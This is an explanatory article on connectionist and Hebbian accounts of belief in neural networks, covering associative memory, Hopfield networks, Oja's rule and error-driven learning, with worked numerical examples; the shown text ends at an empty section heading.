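# How trained neural networks represent and revise beliefs: connectionist and Hebbian accounts

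## What are connectionist networks, and what would count as a belief in one?

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that models thinking with artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple units, loosely patterned on neurons, that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. The older "classical" approach treats the mind as something like a digital computer that stores strings of symbols and operates on them by rule. On the classical view, it is fairly easy to say what a belief might be. The belief that water is H2O, for example, would be a sentence in some inner code, stored in memory until it is needed to answer a question about water. A neural network contains no such sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists hold that information lies in the strengths of the connections. This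 makes it much less clear which part or property of a network, if any, counts as a belief, or what giving up a belief would amount to.

Hebbian accounts belong to the same family. They start from psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal about how connections between neurons grow stronger. Researchers now use "Hebbian" for both a way of learning and a way of storing what a network has learned. The large language models behind current chatbots are also neural networks, but engineers train them by another method, so it is an open question how far either account describes them.

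### Units, connection weights and activations

A unit is the smallest working part of a network. It has an activation, a number that gives its current level of activity. A connection weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. A positive connection weight excites the receiving unit, and a negative one inhibits it. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the corresponding connection weight and adding up the products. Usually it then passes the sum through a simple function f, which may squeeze the result between 0 and 1 or return zero for anything below a threshold. In symbols, a_i = f(Σ_j w_ij · a_j), where w_ij is the connection weight to unit i from unit j.

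Units usually come in layers. Input units take their activations from outside (the brightness of a pixel, say), output units give the result, and hidden units lie in between. In a feed-forward network, activity runs only from input to output, and the same input always gives the same output. A recurrent network also has connections that run back to earlier layers, which give it a rudimentary short-term memory. All the units compute much the same function, so two networks with the same layout can differ in everything they do just because their connection weights differ. Activations change with each new input, but connection weights change only when a learning procedure alters them.

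Such a network might represent a grandmother with a single unit that becomes active only for her. This is local representation, and the "grandmother neuron" is its stock example. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activation across many units represents her, and the same units take part in the patterns for other people and things. Training tends to produce distributed representations even when the designers don't specify them. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English, learned to treat vowels and consonants differently, but no single unit represented either category. Each category had its own characteristic pattern across all the hidden units.

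Distributed patterns have two properties that matter for belief. Damage to a few units slightly blurs many patterns but deletes none, which connectionists call graceful degradation. Patterns can also resemble one another to any degree, so the pattern for a thing carries some information about what the thing is like. The activation patterns for a grandmother and a grandfather can overlap to the extent that the network treats the two people alike, whereas the words "grandmother" and "grandfather" share only some of their spelling.

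### Hebb's proposal and training on errors

Hebb's statement of 1949, which the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Donald Olding Hebb* reproduces, concerns two nerve cells, A and B. When A is close enough to excite B and "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing it", some growth or metabolic change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. Hebb gave no equation. Modellers usually write the idea as

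Δw = η·x·y

where x is the activation of the sending unit, y that of the receiving unit, Δw the change in the connection weight between them, and η (the learning rate) a small number that sets the size of the step. This is the Hebbian learning rule.

The equation simplifies what Hebb wrote, as the handbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models* notes (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism). "Takes part in firing" is causal, but the product x·y measures only whether two units were active together. The equation's behavior also depends on the range of activation values. If activations run from 0 to 1, the product is never negative, so connection weights can only grow. If they run from −1 to +1, a connection weakens whenever one unit is on and the other off. Hebb's own early thinking included weakening. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of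 Behavior*, quotes the master's thesis Hebb wrote seventeen years before his book, in which an excited neuron increases its discharge to active neurons and decreases it to inactive ones.

Error-driven training adjusts a network using the error, the difference between its output and the right answer, which Hebb's rule does not use. For a network with one layer of connections, the delta rule changes each connection weight by Δw = η·(t − y)·x, where t is the target, the output the unit should have given. Only the factor (t − y) differs from Hebb's equation, and it makes the changes stop once the output is right. Hidden units have no given targets, so training them requires another method. The standard one, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works backwards layer by layer, calculating how much each connection weight contributed to it. Every weight then moves a little in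 the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats over a great many examples. Bahroun, Chklovskii and Sengupta (2023), in *Duality Principle and Biologically Plausible Learning*, give the usual reason for doubting that brains use backpropagation, which is that it needs information from across all the layers. Hebb's rule is local, meaning that the change at a connection depends only on the activity at its two ends.

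### Two senses of "Hebbian"

If a network starts with connection weights of zero and learns entirely by Hebb's rule, each learning step adds the outer product of an input pattern and an output pattern to the weights. The outer product is the grid of products between every element of one pattern and every element of the other. After training, the weights are a sum of outer products of paired activity patterns. Hebbian storage means holding associations in this form. Other learning rules can also produce it, which can be shown with a very small network.

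A network with four input units and one output unit can be trained with the delta rule to output +1 for the input (1, 1, −1, −1) and −1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1). In this example, all connection weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1/4, and there is no function f, so the output is the weighted sum of the inputs. The first input produces an output of 0, so the error is +1 and the weights become (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4). With these weights, the second input also produces 0, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The error is −1, so the rule subtracts a quarter of the second input from the weights, which become (0, 1/2, −1/2, 0). The network now gives the correct output for both inputs.

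The delta rule made each of these changes in response to an error, but the Hebbian learning rule would have reached the same four numbers. *Learning in PDP Models* gives the general result that the two rules agree whenever the input patterns are orthogonal (their element-by-element products sum to zero) and each appears once. The network therefore has Hebbian storage even though it never used the Hebbian learning rule. In a second round of training, the rules would give different results. The errors are now zero, so the delta rule changes nothing, while Hebb's rule would add the same amounts again, doubling the outputs to +2 and −2, and would keep adding them for as long as training lasted. If the inputs overlap, the two rules give different results in the first round, for reasons explained by the mathematics of associative memory.

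The example also shows superposed storage, in which many items share one set of connection weights. None of the four weights stores only one association. The first ended at zero because one association raised it by a quarter and the other lowered it by a quarter.

Current literature uses "Hebbian" in both senses, often without saying which. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, define a Hebbian memory purely by its form, as a matrix W = Σ v·kᵀ that sums the outer products of value patterns v with key patterns k, however the matrix came about. Bahroun and colleagues are closer to the learning sense, but they stretch it. They show that fitting a simple linear model by minimising its squared error, with a penalty on large connection weights, gives a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the error that remains on it. They call the rule that reaches this result Hebbian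 because the error can itself be the activity of a receiving neuron. That is a reasonable proposal about how brains might learn from errors, but it removes the distinction between Hebb's rule and the delta rule, which matters when asking what kind of learning produced a belief. Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products, so calling a network Hebbian in the storage sense is informative only if the patterns are ones that the network really uses as cues and answers.

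### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. The network is a stack of blocks, each with two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It compares each token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that token and the ones before it, then adds a blend of their "value" vectors to the token's residual stream, with the best matches contributing most. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. During training,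 backpropagation changes the connection weights to make the actual next token more probable. When the trained model processes a prompt, the connection weights stay fixed and only the activations change.

Researchers often study what those activations contain by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from them, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is there. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this correlation does not establish that the network represents the property, and that the case for representation is stronger if altering the activations also changes the output in the appropriate way.

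### Belief as a functional role

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards something that can be true or false. Believing that it is raining means taking that to be true. The most common account of what makes a state a belief, rather than a hope or a supposition with the same content, is functionalism, which classifies mental states by their typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares mental states to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel as long as it interacts with a computer in the right way. If beliefs are like this, a network's lack of neurons or inner sentences does not rule out its having beliefs.

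Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide the role of a belief into three parts. On the input side, evidence typically produces beliefs, as when someone sees rain and comes to believe that it is raining. Inside the mind, a belief serves as a fixed point in reasoning and combines with others to yield new ones. On the output side, beliefs join with desires to produce action. A person who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will, other things being equal, walk to the fridge. Beliefs also persist when no one is thinking about them. On this working notion, a belief in a network is a state that responds to evidence, persists, combines with other beliefs in inference and guides action.

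The word "typically" matters here because there are apparent exceptions. Some political and religious convictions hardly respond to evidence, and people with Capgras delusion, who insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, may go on living with the supposed impostor and make little effort to find the missing relative. Philosophers disagree about whether such states are beliefs at all. It seems better to treat the role as one that a state can fill more or less fully than as a checklist.

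The associations in the four-input network from the earlier example fill very little of the role of belief. They came from training, they persist, and they determine the network's output. But the network cannot combine two associations to reach a third, and its response to evidence is limited, since a false pairing in the training examples would have changed the connection weights just as a true one did. Association alone therefore falls well short of belief. Much larger networks may do better, but finding out whether language models do requires testing them.

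Two disputes affect how one would look for a belief in a network. The first is about what a belief is. Representationalists think that a believer must have an inner state that represents what is believed, so they would look for that state in the network. Dispositionalists think that a belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, so the network's inner workings matter to them only as the basis of that pattern. The working notion refers to a state, which makes it closer to the representationalist view. If a network's beliefs turned out not to exist as separate states inside it, that would be a bigger problem for representationalists than for dispositionalists. The second dispute is about whether belief requires a mind. Chalmers avoids it by using the term "generalized propositional attitudes", which covers states that play a belief-like role in any system, even a thermostat's representation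 of the temperature. The functional notion can be neutral in the same way, and it does not require consciousness.

Philosophers distinguish dispositional, or standing, beliefs from occurrent ones. Someone who thinks plaid ties are hideous has that dispositional belief even while asleep, and it becomes occurrent when the thought comes to mind. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where he says the connection weights encode dispositional attitudes and the activations encode occurrent ones. In plainer terms, a stored belief is one that the connection weights hold whether or not it is in use, and an active belief is one that is present in the current activations.

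A network produces an active belief afresh each time it receives a cue. The cue sets up a pattern of activation on the input side, and the connection weights turn it into another pattern further on, which is the active belief. The weights contain something closer to a readiness to produce that pattern than to a copy of it. The usual picture of memory as a warehouse, where recalling a belief means fetching a stored item, therefore fits networks badly.

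Transformers don't fit the mapping neatly. Suppose a user begins a prompt by saying that a key is in the blue drawer, and forty sentences later asks where the key is. The model can answer even though reading the prompt hasn't changed its connection weights. The information from the first sentence stayed in the activations for the earlier tokens, where attention could reach it, though it may have played no part in processing the sentences in between. In a person, we would call this a standing belief. Under the mapping it counts as an active belief because it is held in the activations, and it is lost when the conversation ends.

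## How does a Hebbian network store an association and overwrite it?

If a stored belief is a readiness to produce one pattern of activation when another arrives, the simplest network that could hold one is a single layer of connections from cues to answers. Such a network is an associative memory, which returns a stored pattern (the value) when it receives a cue (the key). Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, treated it as an engineering device and left aside its possible role in nervous systems. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, presented it as a model of one group of neurons projecting to another and sketched how the cortex of mammals might contain it. The mathematics is nearly the same in both papers.

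### Writing and reading

A key k is a list of activations on the input units, and a value v is a list of activations on the output units. To store a pair, something outside the network sets both patterns at once, and Hebb's rule adds their outer product to the connection weights. With a learning rate of 1 and connection weights that start at zero, several pairs give

W = Σ v·kᵀ

To read the memory, one presents a key, and each output unit adds up its weighted inputs. That operation is the matrix product W·k. If the key is the one stored with pair r, the result splits into two parts:

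W·k_r = v_r (k_r·k_r) + Σ_{s≠r} v_s (k_s·k_r)

Each bracket holds a dot product, the sum of the element-by-element products of two keys. The first part is the signal, which is the right value multiplied by the squared length of its key, so a key of length 1 returns the value at its stored size. Everything after the plus sign is cross-talk, which consists of the other stored values, each scaled by the overlap between its key and the one presented. Kohonen points out that cross-talk can have the same sign as the stored data or the opposite sign, so it may strengthen or weaken an answer. When all the keys are orthogonal, the overlaps are zero and recall is perfect.

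Anderson called this an "interactive memory" because the stored patterns affect one another. He justified Hebb's product rule by looking for the change in connections that would give the strongest response to a new pattern relative to the average noise from the others. For uncorrelated patterns, the best change is proportional to the pattern itself, which leads to the product of sending and receiving activity. In his model, if each receiving neuron has M inputs and the network stores K pairs, the noise in a recalled pattern has K/M times the power (the sum of squared activations) of the correct pattern. A network with 1,000 inputs per neuron can therefore hold ten unrelated associations with hardly any interference, but at 1,000 associations the noise is as strong as the signal.

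Those figures depend on the keys being nearly orthogonal, as long random patterns are. The keys for real beliefs are not random, because distributed representation gives similar things similar patterns. Beliefs about similar subjects will therefore interfere much more than Anderson's average suggests.

The memory can also reconstruct patterns, though incompletely, when many connections are missing. Kohonen simulated a grid of 140 points with only 4,000 of the possible connections, each joining two points chosen at random. He stored two patterns on top of each other and presented a fragment of each. The network reconstructed both patterns with some gaps, which he attributed to the missing connections.

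### Two associations with overlapping keys

Suppose a network has learned that Ana lives in Lisbon and her brother lives in Madrid. The cues, or keys, are k1 = (1, 0) for Ana and k2 = (0.6, 0.8) for her brother. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6 because questions about the two siblings have much in common. Three output units stand for Lisbon, Madrid and Rome, and the values are v1 = (1, 0, 0) for Lisbon and v2 = (0, 1, 0) for Madrid. The network's answer is the city whose output unit is most active.

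Hebb's rule gives these connection weights, with a row for each city and a column for each input unit:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 |

Reading k1 gives (1, 0.6, 0). The 1 is the signal for Lisbon and the 0.6 is cross-talk from the brother's association. Reading k2 gives (0.6, 1, 0), with Madrid ahead of Lisbon. Both readings give the correct city, each with a margin of 0.4 over the nearest rival.

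Ana now moves to Rome, so the value for k1 should change to v3 = (0, 0, 1). The simplest way to teach the network this is to apply Hebb's rule again with the new pair. This adds v3·k1ᵀ to the matrix, and k1 then retrieves (1, 0.6, 1). Lisbon and Rome are tied because the update added the new association without changing the old one. Nothing in the connection weights marks Lisbon as out of date, since addition gives the same total in any order. A network that learned Rome first and Lisbon second would have exactly the same matrix.

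A second Hebbian write of the new pair breaks the tie by changing Ana's reading to (1, 0.6, 2), so Rome wins. But each write also adds 0.6 to Rome when the cue is the brother. His reading is now (0.6, 1, 1.2), so the network's answer for him is also Rome, although it received no new information about him. A pure Hebbian learner can change its answer only by writing the new association until it outweighs the old one, and the more often it has learned the old one, the more writes it needs. Each of these writes also strengthens the new answer for every similar key.

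The delta rule takes account of what the network already produces. For a matrix of connection weights it is

ΔW = η (v − W·k)·kᵀ

For Ana, the error in brackets is (0, 0, 1) − (1, 0.6, 0) = (−1, −0.6, 1). At the full rate, η = 1, the update subtracts everything the network wrongly produces for k1 and adds what is missing, so her reading becomes exactly (0, 0, 1).

The same update also changes the reading of every other key by the error multiplied by that key's overlap with k1. The brother's reading changes by 0.6 × (−1, −0.6, 1) = (−0.6, −0.36, 0.6), from (0.6, 1, 0) to (0, 0.64, 0.6). Madrid still has the highest value, but its margin has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04.

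| After this step | Ana (k1) | Brother (k2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts learned | (1, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 1, 0) |
| One Hebbian write of Rome | (1, 0.6, 1) | (0.6, 1, 0.6) |
| Two Hebbian writes of Rome | (1, 0.6, 2) | (0.6, 1, 1.2) |
| One delta-rule write instead | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.64, 0.6) |

The margin fell because the delta rule replaced Lisbon with Rome and also removed the 0.6 of Madrid that Ana's cue had been producing. That activity was an error for Ana's cue, but it came from connections that supported the brother's answer, so removing it lowered Madrid's activity by 0.36 when the brother's cue was presented. A write could leave his answer fully intact only if it took his key into account, and the delta rule uses only the key being written.

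Cross-talk also explains why Hebb's rule and the delta rule make different updates when keys overlap. If a new key is orthogonal to the stored keys, it retrieves zero until the network learns its value, so the error equals the value and the two updates are the same. An overlapping key already retrieves a nonzero output before its value is learned, so the error differs from the value.

Training the network on the brother's fact again can repair the damage to his answer. A delta-rule write for him restores (0, 1, 0) but slightly disturbs Ana's answer. Another write for her then disturbs his answer by less than before, and each round of two writes leaves 36 per cent of the previous error. The process ends with both answers exact. By then, the connection from the second input unit to Rome has reached −0.75, which cancels the activity that the first input unit sends to Rome when the question is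 about the brother. Kohonen (1974), in *An Adaptive Associative Memory Principle*, showed that related error-correcting procedures can produce a memory with optimal selectivity. However, these procedures need continued access to the old facts, because a single correction fixes one answer and slightly worsens the answers to similar inputs.

Whether a brain could apply the delta rule depends on whether its neurons could have access to the error. Bahroun and colleagues treat the error as the receiving neuron's own activity. In their simple arrangement, that neuron gets the target through a fixed connection and the network's prediction through the adjustable ones. This still requires a teaching signal from somewhere. The plain Hebbian account avoids that requirement only by assuming that the right output pattern is already present during learning.

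### Cell assemblies and the Hopfield network

Hebb was more concerned with groups of neurons that excite each other, which he called cell assemblies, than with maps from cues to answers. When neurons repeatedly fire together, the connections among them strengthen, until activity in some of them is enough to excite the rest. *Cell Assemblies*, a lecture note, summarises a concept on this account as a strongly interconnected group. Activity circulating in the group can hold the concept in mind for a short time, while the strengthened connections keep it for much longer. In terms of belief, the circulating activity would be an active belief and the connections a stored one.

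Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave a mathematical form to a network of this kind. Every unit connects to every other, and the connection from unit i to unit j has the same strength as the one from j to i. His units were either off (0) or on (1), but the mathematics is simpler with −1 and +1, which most later work uses. To store a set of patterns, the connection weight between two units is the sum, over all the patterns, of the product of their activations:

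w_ij = Σ s_i·s_j, with w_ii = 0

This is Hebbian storage with each pattern acting as its own key, a case Kohonen had already described, but recall works differently. Kohonen's network multiplies the input by the weights once and returns the result. A Hopfield network updates its units one at a time in random order, setting each to +1 if its total weighted input is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Each new value feeds into the next update, and the process continues until no unit changes.

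Hopfield proved that it does stop, using a quantity he called energy by analogy with physics:

E = −½ Σ w_ij·s_i·s_j

Energy is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection disagree. When a unit switches to match its input, the energy falls or stays the same. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach one from which no single switch lowers the energy. The usual picture is a ball rolling into a valley in a landscape. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes Hebbian learning as shaping that landscape, because each application of Hebb's rule lowers the energy of the pattern that is present.

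For example, suppose a network of four units stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which has an energy of −6. A cue with the last unit wrong, (1, 1, −1, 1), has an energy of 0. The other three units each contribute −1 to the last unit's input, giving a total of −3, so it switches to −1. This restores the stored pattern, and no unit changes after that.

Settling also removes a weakness of the linear memory. If a cue is 60 per cent one stored key and 40 per cent another, a linear memory returns the same blend of the two values, which is usually meaningless. A Hopfield network will most probably settle into the pattern that makes up more of the cue. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time when up to five units of the cue were wrong.

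#### How much it can hold

Cross-talk again limits storage. When a network of N units is in one of its stored patterns, the input that holds each unit in place (the signal) has a size of about N. If the K stored patterns are random, the others add noise with a typical size of about √(K·N). A unit receives the wrong input when this noise exceeds the signal and has the opposite sign. At K = 0.14N, the signal is about 2.7 times the typical noise, so only a few units in a thousand receive the wrong input at first. But in this kind of network, each wrong unit affects the input to all the others, so storing slightly more patterns can make errors multiply.

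Hopfield estimated the storage limit from simulations at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In a network of 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. When 15 were stored, about half stayed nearly intact, and the rest drifted to states quite unlike them. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, calculated the critical load for very large networks as about 0.14. Below that load, the network has stable states that match the stored patterns almost perfectly. Those states have the lowest energy only when the load is below 0.05, so between 0.05 and about 0.14 the lowest-energy states are not stored patterns.

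These numbers allow for a few wrong units in each recalled pattern. Montanari and colleagues give an upper bound of N/(4 log N) if every pattern must be recalled without errors. For 1,000 units, that is about 36 patterns, compared with 140 under the looser standard. The figures also assume random patterns. Capacity rises to N if the patterns are orthogonal, and it also rises if each pattern has few active units. Modern Hopfield networks have far higher capacities because they use a more sharply peaked energy function.

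#### States that nobody taught

The four-unit network has a second stable state, (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is the stored pattern with every sign reversed. Its energy is also −6, because energy depends only on whether pairs of units agree. Stable states like this one, which match no stored pattern, are called spurious. Other spurious states are mixtures of stored patterns. For example, if each unit takes the value it has in most of three random stored patterns, the mixture matches each pattern on about three-quarters of the units. Together, the three patterns push each unit towards the majority value, so the mixture can be stable.

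When Hopfield started his 30-unit network from random states, about 85 per cent of trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, which he counted together. Another 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5 per cent ended very close to a stored pattern. Once the network enters one of these meaningless, or spurious, states, it behaves much as it would with a memory, staying there and returning after a small disturbance. But a spurious state doesn't qualify as a belief, because no evidence for that pattern produced it. An observer who saw only the settled state would have no simple way to tell whether it was spurious.

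Similar memories can also merge. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made two of them resemble each other. When the two differed in 30 units, both usually remained stable. With a difference of 20 units, the network usually kept two separate states, but these had shifted away from the patterns it had learned. With a difference of 10, they often merged into one. In the linear memory, by contrast, overlap between Ana's key and her brother's reduced the margin of each answer but still left two answers.

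#### Recall in one direction and in both

Ana's association runs one way, from the units for the question to the units for the city. Activating the Lisbon units has no effect on the question units, so the network can't retrieve who lives there. The matrix does contain that information, because multiplying its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) by the value for Lisbon returns k1 exactly. To use it, the network would need a second set of connections running backwards with the same strengths.

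A Hopfield network has symmetric connections by design. If one pattern covers both Ana and Lisbon, the part for either can bring back the other, within the limits set by capacity. Symmetric connections can store that two things belong together, but not that one leads to the other. Hopfield tried adding one-way terms that linked each pattern to the next in a series. The network would stay near one pattern for a while and then move on, but he couldn't get sequences longer than four states, and even those were unreliable.

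Exact symmetry is unrealistic for brains, where one neuron can connect to another without a connection running back. Without symmetry, the proof that energy always falls no longer holds. But when Hopfield allowed a connection in only one direction between each pair of units, his simulated networks still settled into stable states, though they made more errors.

### Growth, forgetting and Oja's rule

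A Hebbian matrix can always take new patterns, since storing one is only an addition. But Hopfield found that overloading the network makes every stored pattern irretrievable unless it has some way of forgetting. When he stored 500 patterns in 100 units, none of them was stable. The network could still recognise patterns it could no longer recall, because its units changed more slowly at first when the starting state was familiar than when it was new.

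One remedy is to limit the size of each connection weight. Hopfield restricted the weights in a 100-unit network to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and ignored any change that would take a weight outside that range. Recent patterns remained stable, with slightly more noise, while old ones gradually disappeared. Another remedy is to make the weights decay. Siri, Quoy and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Hebbian learning on the dynamics and structure of random networks*, multiply each weight by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 before adding the Hebbian change. As long as the factor is below 1, the weights approach steady values instead of growing forever, and a connection fades if the neuron on either side stays silent.

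Decay also gives Hebbian learning a crude way to overwrite. If all the connection weights in the example shrink to 80 per cent before the network learns of Ana's move, her reading becomes (0.8, 0.48, 1) and her brother's becomes (0.48, 0.8, 0.6). Both answers are correct, each with a margin of 0.2. If the weights shrink to half instead, Ana's reading becomes (0.5, 0.3, 1) and the margin grows to 0.5, but her brother's becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.6), so the network wrongly places him in Rome. Decay weakens old beliefs whether or not anything has contradicted them, so a true belief that isn't rehearsed fades along with a false one.

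Weight growth is a more serious problem when Hebb's rule uses the network's own output instead of a value supplied from outside. In the associative memory, each repetition of a pair adds the same amount to the connection weights. For a single neuron with output y = w·x, however, Hebb's rule changes the weights by η·y·x. Larger weights produce a larger output, which produces a larger change. The squared length of w grows at the rate 2η·y², which is never negative, so the weights grow without limit.

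Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, analysed Hebbian learning with a constraint on this growth. The rule that carries his name is

Δw = η (y·x − y²·w)

The first term is Hebb's. The second shrinks each connection weight in proportion to its own size and to the square of the output, so weights decay fastest when the neuron is most active. The rule uses only information available at the connection or in the receiving neuron. The squared length of w now changes at the rate 2η·y²·(1 − |w|²), which is positive when |w| is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, so the length settles at 1.

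The constraint also affects what the neuron learns. Under Oja's rule, w turns towards the first principal component of the inputs, which for inputs centred on zero is the direction along which they vary most. For inputs that aren't centred on zero, like the keys in the example, w turns towards the direction in which the average squared output is greatest. If the neuron receives k1 and k2 equally often, w approaches about (0.89, 0.45), midway in direction between them, or the same point with both signs reversed. With the positive signs, the neuron's output is about 0.89 for both Ana and her brother. It has learned only what the two cues have in common, so keeping their answers apart would take other neurons or a teaching signal.

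## How do networks trained on their errors learn and forget facts?

In a single layer of connections, the delta rule can keep Ana's answer separate from her brother's because it compares each output unit's activity with a target. Hidden units have no targets, so backpropagation calculates an error for each of them. The resulting rule has almost the same form as Hebb's.

### The gradient as an outer product

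Take any layer in a network, with incoming activations h, connection weights W and summed inputs z = W·h. Let E be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce (half the squared error of the output, for example). The gradient is the grid of numbers that gives how fast E rises as each connection weight increases. The connection weight w_ij can affect E only by changing z_i, and z_i changes by h_j for each unit of change in w_ij. The chain rule therefore gives ∂E/∂w_ij = (∂E/∂z_i)·h_j. If δ is the vector with elements −∂E/∂z_i, one step of gradient descent is

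ΔW = η δ·hᵀ

This is the outer product of an error vector and an input vector. Hebb's rule uses the receiving units' activity in place of δ. In the last layer of a network with squared error and no function f, δ is t − y, which gives the delta rule.

For a hidden layer, δ is the next layer's error vector multiplied by the transpose of the weight matrix connecting the two layers (and by the slope of f, if there is one). Suppose a hidden unit connects to the Lisbon unit with a weight of 0.5 and to the Rome unit with a weight of −0.5. Ana has moved from Lisbon to Rome, so the error is −1 at Lisbon and +1 at Rome. The hidden unit's error is 0.5 × (−1) + (−0.5) × 1 = −1. The negative error means the unit was too active, so every connection that excited it weakens in proportion to the activation it carried.

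For a connection into the hidden unit, that change depends on the errors at two other units and the strengths of the connections leading to them. This information isn't available at either end of the connection being changed, so the rule isn't local. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear that the brain has the backward connections this would require. Researchers have devised more plausible approximations, including one that sends back randomised error signals instead of computing one for each neuron.

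Each training step adds an outer product to a layer's weights, so the final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of these outer products. This sum has the same form as Hebbian storage. Its keys are the hidden patterns that reached the layer at each step, but its values are errors instead of answers. The hidden patterns changed as earlier layers learned, so they may not be cues that the trained network uses.

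### When error-driven learning looks Hebbian

Under some conditions, the update resembles a Hebbian one in direction as well as form. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, study networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every connection weight by a small fraction γ at each step. The full update is then g − γW, where g is the learning signal (for gradient descent, δ·hᵀ). Near the end of training, the weights W stop changing on average, so the average of g equals γW.

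The average Hebbian update for the same layer is the average of z·hᵀ. Its direction can be compared with that of the learning signal by multiplying the two grids element by element and adding the products. Because z = W·h, the sum is γ times the average squared length of z, which is positive whenever the layer is active. Hebb's rule always enlarges the connection weights and decay always shrinks them, so any learning signal that balances decay must, on average, point partly in the Hebbian direction. The derivation doesn't depend on g. For gradient descent, Koplow and colleagues also derive a stronger result, that the two updates tend to agree on individual inputs, but it requires the layer's input vectors to have nearly equal lengths.

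They tested this on small networks that learned to reproduce the outputs of another network. They measured agreement using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. As a control, they replaced the error with the output of a randomly initialised network, from which nothing can be learned.

| Learning signal and network | No decay | γ = 0.00005 | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
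|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, MLP | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Gradient descent, transformer | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Random signal, MLP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Random signal, transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the table's random control, a signal that teaches the MLP nothing still came to look half Hebbian. A neuroscientist who observes Hebbian changes at a synapse therefore can't infer that the brain learns by Hebb's rule, or that it doesn't learn from errors. The results also don't make gradient descent a kind of Hebbian learning, because at the balance point the learning signal mostly replaces what decay removes, which maintains existing associations more than it forms new ones. When Koplow and colleagues trained a network by Oja's rule to classify images, it performed poorly, and its learning signal did not align with that of gradient descent.

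Other conditions weaken or reverse the effect. Random noise in the connection weights tends to enlarge them. When the noise is strong enough compared with the decay, the learning signal has to shrink the weights, so it points in the anti-Hebbian direction. In the noise experiments, the networks that did best on new data had alignments near zero. In larger networks, some or all layers were often anti-Hebbian even with strong decay. Koplow and colleagues have no theory of when this happens, so it is unclear whether large language models show the effect.

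### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Well before a network reaches any such balance, it learns its facts in a characteristic order. The standard demonstration is a network that David Rumelhart trained in 1990 on simple statements about living things. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) described it and ran it again in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Each item, such as robin, salmon or oak, has its own input unit. Another group of input units stands for four relations: *isa*, *has*, *can* and *is*. The output units stand for attributes. For the input "robin can", the correct outputs are *grow*, *move* and *fly*.

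The item units feed a layer of eight hidden units, whose activations are the network's internal representation of the item. The network learns these activation patterns. The inputs for robin and canary are no more alike than those for robin and oak, so any similarity between the hidden patterns for robin and canary must come from training.

After 25 passes through the training set, the hidden patterns had no sensible order, and the pattern for oak was closer to the one for canary than to the one for pine. After 200 passes, the network clearly separated plants from animals but still grouped pine with daisy. By 500 passes, it had learned the whole hierarchy, separating trees from flowers and birds from fish. Items acquired similar patterns because the correct answers for them were similar.

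The shared patterns also support a simple kind of inference. After the main training, McClelland and colleagues taught the network only that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing, mixing this with the old examples. The sparrow acquired a hidden pattern close to those of robin and canary, and the network then produced suitable answers about what a sparrow can do and has, which it had never been taught. For attributes on which the known birds differ, it produced intermediate activations. The four-input network described earlier couldn't do this. The new answers come from the similarity between patterns, without a separate step of reasoning from "sparrows are birds" to "sparrows have wings".

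Children's concepts develop in a similar order. According to Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, infants begin in their first year by grasping only broad categories and later learn subtler distinctions. The psychologist Frank Keil asked older children whether sentences such as "This chair is an hour long" were silly or acceptable. Kindergarten children separated only two or three kinds of thing by what could sensibly be said of them, and older children separated more. This makes the network a plausible model of the order of learning, but the similarity is too general to show that children learn by backpropagation.

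### False beliefs partway through learning

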